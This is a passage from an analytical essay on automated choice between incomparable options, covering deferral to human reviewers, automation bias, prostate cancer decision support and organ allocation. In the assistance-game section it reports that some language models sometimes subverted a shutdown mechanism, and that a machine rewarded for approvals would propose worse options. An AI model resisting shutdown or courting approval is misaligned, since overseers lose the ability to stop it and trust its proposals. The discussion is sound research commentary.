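Plan 1 gives the first patient a better prospect, and the second patient has an even chance of A-minus or B under either plan, so plan 1 seems better overall. But no outcome of plan 1 is better than any outcome of plan 2, because whichever two outcomes are compared, at least one patient's treatments are incomparable. Tarsney and colleagues take this as evidence against incomparability. A designer who keeps incomparable options has to accept that one plan can be better than another even though none of its possible outcomes is better than any of the other's.

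### When offices make different trade-offs

Inconsistency can be costly even when no patient switches treatment. Suppose two wards treat equal numbers of patients and each has two policies.

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | (10, 0) | (8, 5) |
| Ward 2 | (10, 0) | (5, 4) |

Ward 1 gives survival a weight of 0.8 and picks (10, 0), while Ward 2 gives it 0.3 and picks (5, 4). Both weights may be reasonable, and both picks are undominated. The two picks add up to (15, 4). If each ward had picked its other policy, the total would have been (18, 5), which is better on both criteria. Using any single weight strictly between 0 and 1 in both wards would have avoided this.

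In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, Tammy Tengs and John Graham (1996) estimated such losses in the United States. They collected data on the cost, effectiveness and actual use of 185 life-saving measures, then calculated which combination would save the most lives for the same money. The country was spending about $21.4 billion a year on these measures and preventing about 56,700 deaths. The best combination would have prevented about 60,200 more.

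These figures describe American spending three decades ago. Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman later objected to how opponents of regulation used them, because most of the environmental measures in the data had never taken effect, so repealing existing rules would not have freed most of the money. The calculation also counts lives but omits other reasons to spend more in some places, such as whether people accepted a risk voluntarily. Some of the apparent waste may serve these other values, but that could justify the extra deaths only where offices differ for reasons they can defend, and not where they differ because nobody compared their weights.

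### When the same people lose every time

A uniform rule creates a different problem, because it can reject the same people everywhere. Suppose ten employers each reject half of the same borderline applicants. If each employer tosses its own coin, all ten reject only one applicant in 1,024. If they all use the same program with the same tie-break, all ten reject half of the applicants.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue that arbitrariness alone does not usually make a decision a moral concern. They argue that an arbitrary decision becomes one when a single system applies it so widely that people lose access to a large range of opportunities for no good reason. They consider adding randomness as one remedy, so that different people lose out in different places.

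Choosing at random doesn't create more jobs, so the same number of applicants are rejected each time. Repeated rejection can also be justified, as when ten hospitals all refuse to hire an unqualified surgeon.

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson (2024) argue more broadly that everyone who could benefit from a scarce good may have a claim to it. Always giving it to the people with the highest scores gives no weight to the claims of those just below the cut-off, even though the scores are uncertain predictions. A lottery can give each person a chance that reflects the strength of their claim.

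The size of this loss depends on the differences between people. Suppose a clinic has one place on a therapy course each year for five years, and the same two patients apply every time. The clinic estimates that a course has a 52% chance of helping the first patient and a 48% chance of helping the second.

| Method | Expected successful courses | Chance that the second patient never gets a place |
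|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 2.60 | 100% |
| Even lottery | 2.50 | About 3% |
| Taking turns, first patient first | 2.52 | 0% |

The lottery loses a tenth of a successful course over five years, which is probably less than the error in the estimates. If the chances were 90% and 10%, it would lose two successful courses out of 4.5, which is much harder to justify. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim would reduce the loss but not eliminate it. Taking turns does better than the even lottery in this example, but it requires a record of who went last.

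Offices can be fair between people and efficient as a group if they all use the same trade-off between survival, function and money, and draw lots only among people who come out close together under it. They should draw once for each patient, because repeating the draw at every transfer would again make it possible for a patient to move from A to A-minus.

### Checks for a reviewer

Because a log of single decisions can't reveal these problems, the reviewer needs to link each person's decisions in order, with the options available each time, and then run three checks.

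1. *Replay sequences.* Compare each person's final option with everything that was available to them earlier. If an earlier option was better, find out whether the program passed it up or an unforeseeable event removed it. A program that picks at random needs many replays. If a sequence goes wrong with probability 1/4, ten replays will miss the fault about 6% of the time.
2. *Swap the order of offers.* A patient on A who is offered A-minus first will refuse it, and can then end up only on A or B. If offering B first leads to A-minus, the order of the offers is causing the loss.
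3. *Compare like cases across sites.* Send the same test cases to every office and vary one criterion until the decision changes. This shows the trade-off each office is using, and the reviewer can ask for reasons where the trade-offs differ. The reviewer should also count how many people every office rejects. If three offices each reject half of the applicants independently, about one in eight will be rejected by all three. If the real figure is close to one half, the same people are losing each time, and the offices should be able to name a relevant requirement that those people fail to meet.

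## Handing the choice to a person, or waiting

A program with consistent rules still picks between A and B, and a hospital may not want a program to make that choice. The alternative is *deferral*, which means passing the choice to a person or postponing it. But reviewers take time and make mistakes, and patients can get worse while they wait, so a designer has to decide which cases to defer.

### The assistance game

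Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this decision as an "off-switch game". Benavoli and colleagues developed it into an "assistance game", in which a machine tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is.

1. The person compares some pairs of options, and the machine uses her answers to estimate how much she values each option.
2. The machine finds a new option that might be better than the current one.
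3. The machine puts the new option into effect, does nothing, or defers to the person.
4. If the machine defers, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which keeps the current option.

The machine's payoff is the value of the resulting option to the person. Suppose a patient's current treatment is worth 0, and the machine estimates that a new one has a 60% chance of being worth 4 and a 40% chance of being worth −3. Switching without asking is worth 1.2 on average, and keeping the current treatment is worth 0. A supervisor who never errs would approve the new treatment only if it were better, so deferring to that supervisor is worth 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, on average.

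If the supervisor gets one answer in ten wrong, deferring is still worth 2.04. If she gets more than a third wrong, acting is better. (A fixed error rate keeps the arithmetic simple. In the main version of the model, she errs more often when the two options are close in value.)

Now suppose the machine is certain that the new treatment is worth 4. Acting is worth 4, while deferring to the supervisor who errs one time in ten is worth only 3.6, because the only difference she can make is to reject a good treatment. Benavoli and colleagues prove the general result for a *boundedly rational* supervisor, who sometimes errs because her time or ability is limited. The machine stays under her supervision only if it models its uncertainty about what she wants. That uncertainty is not sufficient, because even an uncertain machine does better to act without her if she errs too often.

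Avoiding supervision would do no harm if the machine's certainty were justified. But the result also applies to a machine that is certain and wrong, such as one that makes a single estimate of her preferences with no margin of error. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone comparisons. A machine of this kind never deferred, while machines that estimated their uncertainty, by any of three methods, sometimes did.

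If a machine is penalised for each question it asks its supervisor, a machine that is certain won't defer even to a supervisor who never errs. In the example, an uncertain machine would stop asking her once the penalty per question exceeded 1.2. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise the machine for asking. A hospital can't ignore its reviewers' wages, but it can include them in a staffing budget, where managers will see them, instead of in the program's objective.

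Rewarding the machine for approvals is also risky. Suppose it could instead propose a treatment with a 95% chance of being worth 1 and a 5% chance of being worth −1. A machine that maximises the chance of approval would propose this treatment, even though it is worth 0.95 with a perfect supervisor and the other treatment is worth 2.4. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that the proposals are good. The paper calls maximising approvals a "corporate" strategy, because companies that charge for each use of a model earn more from frequent exchanges.

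The game also assumes that the off switch works. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### When the supervisor can't rank the options either

In the version for incomplete preferences, each option has a score on each of several criteria, and the supervisor keeps the current option unless the new one is better. Suppose the patient is on B (0, 10), the machine proposes A (10, 0), and both the machine and the supervisor know these scores.

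| Machine's action | Result |
|---|---|
| Act | A |
| Do nothing | B |
| Defer | B, because A is not better |

Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the supervisor makes no errors and can leave options unranked, neither acting nor doing nothing is ever better than deferring. Letting the supervisor leave options unranked removes the problem with forced answers, which make a rational person look error-prone.

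But "never worse" is a weak guarantee. In the table, acting is also undominated, so the theorem allows the machine to defer but doesn't require it. When it does defer, the patient stays on whichever treatment she started with, which here is B. A designer needs to add a rule that the program defers when its options are unranked, and needs a supervisor who does more than report that she can't rank them either.

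Benavoli and colleagues also expect more deferrals in this version, because several sets of values are harder to estimate than one and leave the machine more uncertain.

### Chang's proposal

People already take part in machine decisions in several ways, such as starting a weapon, aborting its output or setting the weights in a formula. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes another way, designing machines that recognise hard choices and bring people in to settle them. She doesn't want to limit machines to giving advice. Banks' algorithms already determine who gets a mortgage, and she doubts any government could reverse this worldwide.

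Chang's argument depends on separating parity from incomparability. She holds that incomparability always permits deciding by coin toss and that parity never does. A designer who rejects parity needs a different reason to involve a person, such as accountability or a patient's right to decide about their own body.

Chang thinks a person can create a new reason by committing to one of the options. Her example, in a February 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*), is someone who commits to becoming a philosopher instead of a lawyer. Machines can't do this on someone's behalf. People can also drift into whatever is easiest, which Chang thinks would be a shame. She compares a machine that settles such choices to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career. The career may be a good one, but the child has given up some control over who she becomes.

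The comparison with the parents also counts against some human reviewers, such as a doctor who commits to survival on a patient's behalf. This difficulty doesn't appear in the assistance game because the supervisor is also the person who benefits. In a hospital they are usually different people, so a program that can't rank A and B should send the choice to the patient where possible, with a doctor to check the figures and explain them.

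Chang leads a project on these ideas with Nick Hawes, a professor of robotics at Oxford. It is one of 20 projects that received public seed grants of up to £200,000, according to *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project using simplified "toy" models. In one strand, on recruitment, the system would alert the hiring committee when two candidates are on a par, and the committee's members would say which values matter most for the post. Another strand is a prototype app that uses a language model to help people make personal decisions. Neither page reports a test of whether the software flags the right cases or helps people choose better.

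In the recruitment design, the committee's answer is also meant to shape how the algorithm handles later cases. That would help keep decisions consistent, but a commitment made while comparing two candidates would become a policy for applicants the committee has not considered. The committee should review it as a policy before the algorithm applies it.

Language models may be especially poor at recognising hard choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares their answers with people's judgments about which patient should receive a kidney. The models tended to give a single recommendation even where people persistently disagreed. Further training on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, but not reliably in the cases where people did. The variation in a model's answers also didn't resemble the variation between people, so a hospital can't decide which cases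 to defer simply by asking a model several times and checking whether its answers differ.

### Whether people would choose any better

Wang argues that human review is not enough in many settings where AI agents work. For example, no passenger could approve every trajectory a self-driving car picks. In slower settings, there may be too many cases to review, or nobody with both the knowledge and the authority to decide. A designer can still ask people to approve the rule in advance, as policymakers could with the liver-allocation policies, but the program then has to apply it to cases they didn't foresee.

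Another objection is that people may choose as arbitrarily as a program. Benavoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often choose in two stages: they discard the dominated options, then choose among the rest by a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. A program that discards dominated treatments and draws from the rest follows the same procedure.

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) gives some evidence of this. Participants chose between two values in each of ten scenarios, and some reversed their choice when the order of the options changed. The paper treats a reversal as a sign of near-indifference, but someone deeply torn might also reverse, and only a small-improvement test would distinguish the two cases. In both cases, the order of the options influenced the answer, as it does in Python's max().

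People who make a choice may give reasons that played no part in it. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most participants didn't notice the switch, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. So a reviewer's written justification doesn't prove that she decided for that reason.

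Someone who accepts Chang's view can reply that a commitment can be real without preceding the choice. A doctor may decide to put survival first without a prior reason and then stand by that priority. A hospital can test whether she does by giving her similar cases later, with the options in a different order. If she applies the same priority again, or can point to a relevant difference between the cases, her stated reason has some influence on her choices. If her answers follow the order of the options, choosing at random would take less effort and be more honest.

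Handing the choice to people preserves some variety. In the *Trilemma* study, 52% to 74% of participants with stable answers took the majority side, depending on the scenario. When frontier models favoured the same side, they did so in 87% to 99% of trials with stable answers. A hospital that replaces many reviewers with one model may therefore end up applying a narrow majority view in nearly every case. In three of the ten scenarios, including the conflict between honesty and equity on which people were most torn, most of the models' answers went against the human majority.

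### What to show the reviewer

A program that defers to a person can present a single recommendation or a set of options. Most experiments on this use *conformal prediction sets*, which are built to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. The set is larger when the program is less certain.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Dongping Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a large online experiment that compared conformal prediction sets with a single top prediction and with a list of fixed length. On easy images, people who saw the sets were no more accurate than the others, and sometimes less. On images unlike those the model had learned from, the sets helped somewhat, especially when small. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which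 people were more accurate with sets that varied in size than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. This suggests that people can use a set's size to judge how doubtful the case is.

Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez (2024) tested whether people should be free to ignore the set. In their study, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, the 2,751 participants performed better when they had to choose from the set than when they could also answer outside it. But the restriction can also cause errors, because someone who would have been right alone can't give the right answer if the set leaves it out. The same researchers examined this problem with Suhas Thejaswi in a later paper.

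All of these tasks have a correct answer, such as the object in a photograph, while the choice between A and B may not. The experiments show that people can use a set sensibly, but no measure of accuracy could show that a set improves choices between incomparable treatments. The case for presenting both A and B is that a single recommendation would hide a conflict the reviewer is there to settle.

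*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgment or other evidence points elsewhere, strengthens the case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
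|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Training people to use AI may not remove automation bias. In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. One group saw advice without errors, and the other saw deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small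 and used written cases rather than real patients.

These results weaken the argument for deferral in the assistance game. Suppose the supervisor approves 95% of good proposals but also 80% of bad ones, because she usually goes along with the machine. In the earlier example, deferring is then worth 1.32 instead of 2.4. Letting the machine act alone is worth 1.2, so the hospital would gain little by paying for the review.

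Having reviewers form a view before they see the machine's answer can reduce the bias. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar measures with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

For an unranked pair, the screen should show every undominated option in random order, with its scores and the criteria that conflict. It should also show which options the program discarded, so the reviewer can catch mistakes, and state what will happen if she doesn't answer. If the hospital also wants to show a preferred option, it should wait until she has recorded her own view.

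### Waiting as an option

While a patient's case is in a queue, she stays on her current treatment or gets none, so waiting has to be scored for survival and function like any other option. Waiting is useful only if something will change in the meantime, such as a test result arriving, someone who can decide becoming available, or the patient working out whether survival or function matters more to her.

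To decide whether to wait, the designer should compare the harm of delay with the harm of a wrong pick, and ask which of them can be undone.

| | A wrong pick can be undone | A wrong pick can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Delay does little harm | Pick now and correct it later | Wait for a person |
| Delay does lasting harm | Pick now and review soon | Compare the likely harms |

When A and B are incomparable, a "wrong pick" can mean the treatment the patient would have rejected if someone had asked her. Suppose a program that doesn't ask would give patients the wrong, irreversible treatment 40% of the time, and waiting a day to talk to the patient carries a 2% risk of serious deterioration. If the conversation always prevents a wrong pick, waiting is better unless the deterioration is more than 20 times as bad as the wrong treatment. If the wait is a week and the risk is 14%, that threshold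 falls to about three times as bad. If the conversation prevents only half of the wrong picks, both thresholds halve.

The comparison weighs one harm against another, so a designer who refuses to set exchange rates between harms can't make it precisely. But someone who can't say whether one harm is 12 or 15 times as bad as another may still be sure that it is less than 20 times as bad, which is enough to justify waiting a day in the first case.

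The case in the last cell of the table requires planning. Benavoli and colleagues note that an aircraft's autopilot can be shut down safely because a qualified pilot is there to take over, and that a system without such a person needs a fail-safe state. A hospital can likewise keep a doctor on call for these cases, or specify a holding treatment that leaves both A and B open. If it does neither, the program will impose a delay that nobody has judged safe.

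### Fifty hours of review a day

Suppose a hospital's program handles 10,000 cases a day and defers 2% of them to human reviewers. At 15 minutes each, those 200 cases take 50 hours to review. If one reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, the hospital needs at least nine reviewers, plus some spare capacity for busy days. If the program defers 3% one day, the work rises to 75 hours.

Now suppose managers cut the staffing to 10 hours and leave the program unchanged. Something else has to give way.

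| What gives way | Result |
|---|---|
| Time per case | 3 minutes instead of 15 |
| Number reviewed | 40 cases reviewed, 160 sent to the default |
| Waiting time | The backlog grows by 160 cases a day |
| Deferral rate | The program defers 0.4% of cases instead of 2% |

Cutting the time per case to three minutes probably increases automation bias, because reviewers may have enough time to approve a recommendation but not to question it. If cases wait instead, the backlog reaches 1,600 after ten days, and a patient who joins the end of the queue waits 40 days. Lowering the deferral rate is the hardest change to notice, because reviewers still have 15 minutes for each case they see. But because of the budget, the program now chooses for 160 patients a day whose cases it would once have referred.

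If the hospital can properly review only 40 cases, it should choose them by how much harm a wrong pick could do and whether anyone could reverse it. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that whether to delegate a decision to AI depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, rather than on how high the stakes are. That is a reasonable way to identify hard choices, since A is plainly better than A-minus however much depends on it. But it is a poor way to ration review, because two painkillers may be as hard to rank as A and B even though a random draw between them does the patient little harm.

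Managers should decide in advance what the program does when reviewers run out of time, and record each case where they do. They should also track how many minutes reviewers spend on each case and occasionally add test cases with a known error. If reviewers approve almost everything and miss most of the planted errors, the hospital should give them more time or send them fewer cases.

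## Medical decision support

Men with localised prostate cancer, which has not spread beyond the prostate, face a real choice like the one between the hospital's invented treatments A and B. They can have the prostate removed, have radiotherapy, or hold off treatment while doctors monitor the cancer. Each option is better than the others on some outcome that matters to patients, so a program that recommends only one has to trade one outcome off against another.

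### Surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring

The British ProtecT trial randomly assigned men to the three courses. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) followed 1,643 men, aged 50 to 69 at diagnosis, for a median of 15 years. The men also filled in yearly questionnaires, and *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues) reports their answers for years 7 to 12.

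| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer (15 years) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body (15 years) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Wore pads for urinary leakage (years 7 to 12) | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse (year 7) | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Had faecal leakage (year 12) | 6% | 6% | 12% |
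| Got up at least twice a night to urinate (year 12) | 47% | 34% | 48% |

Only 45 men died of prostate cancer, and the differences in deaths between the groups could easily be due to chance. The difference in how many men's cancer spread is clearer. Surgery and radiotherapy each roughly halved that number, to 26 men with surgery and 27 with radiotherapy.

No treatment is at least as good as another on every row, even if a program ignores the small differences in deaths and cancer spread. Monitoring preserved erections best, radiotherapy led to the least urinary leakage, and men who had surgery got up least at night. All three treatments are therefore undominated, and none is best.

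Monitoring is a form of waiting, because it leaves the other two treatments open. By the end of the follow-up, 61% of the men in the monitoring group had had surgery or radiotherapy, and 24% were alive and untreated for the cancer. The table lists men by the group they were assigned to, so the monitoring column includes side effects of later treatment. At 12 years, 3% of the men who stayed on monitoring wore pads, compared with 16% of those who went on to surgery or radiotherapy. The men who switched may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than the randomised one.

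The trial is also old. Doctors diagnosed the men between 1999 and 2009, without the MRI scans that now help identify low-risk cancers. A recent review, *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, warns against applying the trial's monitoring figures directly to men whom doctors have confirmed as low-risk using current methods.

### Three weightings and three recommendations

Suppose a program adds up the harms per 100 men for each treatment and picks the treatment with the lowest total. It counts 1 for each man who lacks erections firm enough for intercourse and 1 for each man who wears pads, using the top of each range in the table. It gives larger weights to faecal leakage and to metastasis (the spread of cancer to other parts of the body).

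| Weight on metastasis | Weight on faecal leakage | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 205 | 183 | 191 | Surgery |
| 3 | 5 | 139 | 150 | 156 | Monitoring |
| 10 | 1 | 181 | 159 | 143 | Radiotherapy |

In the first row, for example, the total for monitoring is the sum of 9.4 × 10 for metastasis, 6 × 5 for faecal leakage, 70 for lack of erections and 11 for pads. If the weight on faecal leakage stays at 5, the recommendation switches from monitoring to surgery once the weight on metastasis is more than about 5.3 times the weight on wearing pads.

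All three weightings are defensible. A man who has seen a relative die of cancer might choose a weight of 10 for metastasis. A man in his late sixties who expects to die of something else might choose 3. The trial gives some support for his expectation, since only 45 of the 356 men who died in it died of prostate cancer.

Researchers have tried to measure such weights. In *Survival gains needed to offset persistent adverse treatment effects*, King, Viney and colleagues (2012) asked 422 Australian men, 357 of whom had had localised prostate cancer, to choose between pairs of imaginary health states. From these choices, they estimated that it would take 4.0 months of extra life to make up for lasting severe erectile dysfunction, 27.7 months for severe urinary leakage and about two years for severe bowel problems. Bowel problems therefore counted about six times as much as erectile dysfunction,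 which makes the weight of 5 in the table plausible.

A program that used the average of 27.7 months as its standard weight would assign many patients a weight that doesn't match their preferences, because King and colleagues found considerable variation from man to man. The reported interval of 26.9 to 28.5 months is narrow, but it describes only the uncertainty about the average.

The choice of outcomes matters as much as the weights. The COMPARE study, *Evaluating the Trade-Offs Men with Localized Prostate Cancer Make* (2020), questioned men within a week of diagnosis, before they had decided on treatment. According to a later research protocol, *Metastatic prostate cancer men's attitudes towards treatment of the local tumour*, the men would on average give up 0.68 percentage points of survival for a one-point improvement in urinary function, and 0.28 points for a one-point improvement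 in the chance of keeping erections.

Compared with monitoring, surgery left about 13 more men in 100 wearing pads and 12 more without erections. If the COMPARE weights apply in proportion, the average man would want about 12 percentage points of extra survival in return (13 × 0.68 + 12 × 0.28). Surgery reduced deaths from prostate cancer by at most 0.9 percentage points, so monitoring is clearly better by this calculation. But the calculation leaves out metastasis, which can require years of further treatment even when it isn't fatal, and including it could reverse the result.

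Donovan and colleagues set no threshold for how large a difference must be to matter, so that patients and doctors could judge for themselves. A program can also leave that judgment to them by showing the outcomes before any total.

### Ranked lists and Watson for Oncology

Sanghera, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2020) note in *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* that British guidelines recommended offering all three options to men with low-risk prostate cancer. When software turns a guideline like this into a ranked list, it can hide the fact that the guideline left the choice open.

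IBM's Watson for Oncology, which the company no longer sells, classed cancer treatments as recommended, "for consideration" or not recommended. McDougall (2019) argues in *Computer knows best?* that if such a system's value judgments are fixed and hidden, medicine may return to a more paternalistic style in which patients have less say. She calls for "value-flexible" AI that responds to each patient's values and goals and helps doctors discuss them.

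The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should We Be Afraid of Medical AI?* (2019) that McDougall confuses AI in general with machine learning, overlooks how large datasets could make treatment more personal, and fails to distinguish giving advice from making a decision.

The point about advice is the strongest, since a doctor can ignore a ranked list. But doctors tend to follow a machine's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and the patient may never learn that a different treatment would have ranked first under other values. The point about data is weaker, because more data on men like the patient would improve the estimates of his own risks but would not show how bad he thinks urinary leakage is.

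Standards for writing decision rules can have the same effect as a ranked list. Some developers turn clinical guidelines into software with *Decision Model and Notation*, a standard for decision tables in which each row pairs conditions with an output. The "hit policy" setting determines what happens if several rows apply. By default, only one row may apply to any case. Other settings return the first matching row or all matching rows.

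Suppose a guideline offers three treatments to low-risk men, and the developer gives each treatment a row in the table. Under the default setting the table is invalid, so the developer has to add conditions, perhaps an invented age limit, until only one row applies. Under the "first" setting, the program returns whichever treatment the developer listed first. The standard can represent an open choice only if the developer selects the "collect" setting, which returns all three.

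A value-flexible program for prostate cancer could work with ranges of weights:

1. It shows the patient the outcomes for each treatment, adjusted for his age and risk where the data allow.
2. It asks how bad each harm would be for him, and accepts a range as an answer.
3. It removes any treatment that another one beats throughout the range.
4. It shows what remains and which answer would change the result.

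If faecal leakage has a weight of 5 and a patient says metastasis is 6 to 10 times as bad as wearing pads, only surgery remains. If he says 3 to 10 times, both surgery and monitoring remain, and the program can show him that the choice depends on whether his answer is above or below 5.3. If he can't say which, he has a hard choice to discuss with his doctor. If he has already lost his erections for another reason, he can set the weight on losing them to zero, which a fixed list wouldn't allow.

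### The values of medical language models

A patient who asks a language model for advice gets no list of weights, but researchers can estimate weights from its recommendations. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, did this with 50 written cases that set four values of medical ethics against each other:

- *autonomy*, or respecting the patient's wishes
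- *beneficence*, or acting in the patient's best interest
- *nonmaleficence*, or avoiding foreseeable harm
- *justice*, or balancing individual and public goods fairly.

Each case offers two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60. Twelve language models then answered each of the remaining 50 cases ten times, and 25 physicians in the United States answered each case once.

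In 82% of the cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. The physicians disagreed much more, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option had the support of more than 70% of them. The models' answers varied no more in the cases that divided the physicians than in the others. When the researchers dropped the instruction to choose and let the models decline, about 99% of the responses still recommended one option.

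Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. Each physician answered only once, so the study doesn't show how consistent a single physician would be. An individual physician may be as predictable as a model. But patients can seek a second opinion from another physician, while a hospital that installs one model applies the same priorities to every patient.

To estimate those priorities, the researchers labelled each option by whether it promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). They then looked for the four weights that best predict a model's choices. Suppose a hold scores one point higher than a discharge on beneficence and nonmaleficence, and one point lower on autonomy and justice. If the weights are 0.5 for beneficence, 0.5 for nonmaleficence, 1.2 for autonomy and 0.3 for justice, the weighted total is −0.5. The formula converts this into a 38% chance of recommending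 the hold. The researchers rescaled each set of weights to add up to 100%.

The physicians as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7%. Four models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave it 6.1% to 12.8%, and their priorities were further from the group's than those of 95% of the individual physicians. The other eight models were within the physicians' range. Since every case states what the patient or the patient's representative wants, a low share for autonomy suggests a model recommends overriding those wishes more readily than the physicians did.

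The shares depend on labels that are open to dispute. When eight physicians labelled the cases again, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. With the new labels, six of the twelve models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order of all four values. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed less. So the study supports the claim that GPT 5.2 is further from these physicians than Gemini 3 Pro is, but gives weaker support to claims about a model's exact order of values.

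The physicians were volunteers, mostly recruited through academic hospitals, and nobody asked patients for their priorities. The researchers also wrote the cases to make deferring difficult, so the results don't show whether a model would ask for more information or call in a colleague when it could.

The models' explanations could mislead a reviewer. On average, they mentioned 86% of the values at stake, with both sides counted equally, but the recommendation that followed rarely changed. A balanced discussion is useful to a patient, but it isn't evidence that the program treats the choice as open.

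### Quality-adjusted life years

A health service dividing a budget among thousands of patients has to compare one patient's gain with another's, so it can't use each patient's own weights. Many services use the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as a fraction. Ten years at a quality of 0.6 are worth 6 QALYs, and seven years at 0.9 are worth 6.3, so the shorter life ranks higher. Raising the 0.6 to 0.65 reverses the order.

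This completes the ranking, because any two treatments now have totals the health service can compare. The quality scores usually come from surveys of the public, which makes them easier to defend than weights an engineer picked. The results can still be arbitrary when totals are close, as they are in prostate cancer.

Sanghera and colleagues used the ten-year results of ProtecT to project costs and QALYs over the rest of the men's lives. They calculated the net benefit by valuing each QALY at £20,000 and subtracting the cost of care. These are the results for men under 65.

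| Treatment | QALYs | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 15.36 | £15,359 | £290,279 |
| Surgery | 15.25 | £12,939 | £290,487 |
| Radiotherapy | 15.32 | £14,746 | £289,754 |

(The last column comes from 10,000 simulations, so it doesn't exactly match the other two.)

Surgery was the best value by £208, but monitoring was the best value if a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) was worth more than £24,000. British authorities at the time accepted any figure from £20,000 to £30,000, so either option could be the best value within the official range. In the simulations, surgery had about a 40% chance of being the best value at £20,000 per QALY, and the other two options had about 30% each. For men with riskier cancers, surgery had at least a 70% chance.

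The model also leaves out much of what makes the choice hard. It groups men by whether their cancer is stable, has progressed or has spread, and assigns everyone in a group the same quality score, averaged over the three treatments. A man whose cancer is stable therefore gets the same score whether or not surgery has left him incontinent. The scores come from the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, but not continence or sex. The model produces a complete ranking of the treatments, but the ranking barely reflects the side effects that distinguish them.

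When patients compete for the same resource, a plain QALY total counts a gain equally whoever receives it, so it gives no priority to the sickest patients or to those who have had the least healthy life so far. People who also care about those things again have several criteria and no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

### Organs and ventilators

Organ allocation systems have to rank every patient because each organ can go to only one. The liver study by Bertsimas and colleagues left the choice of ranking rule to policymakers, and the United States now makes part of that choice in public. In March 2023, its transplant network began allocating donor lungs by a *composite allocation score* of up to 100 points. Lungs were the first organ to change under a 2018 plan to allocate all organs by this kind of score.

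| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 |
| Expected survival after the transplant | 25 |
| Access, mainly priority for children | 25 |
| Biological barriers to finding a match | 15 |
| Ease of getting the organ to the patient | 10 |

Suppose two adults who could receive the same lung differ only in urgency and expected survival, each worth up to 25 points. The first earns 20 points for urgency and 10 for survival, and the second earns 12 and 19. The second patient gets the lung by 31 points to 30. If the maximum were 30 for urgency and 20 for survival, the first patient would get it by 32 to 29.6. The weights decide who gets the lung, as in any weighted sum. But a committee proposed them in public and took comments before adopting them, and a patient's doctor can see how they affected the result.

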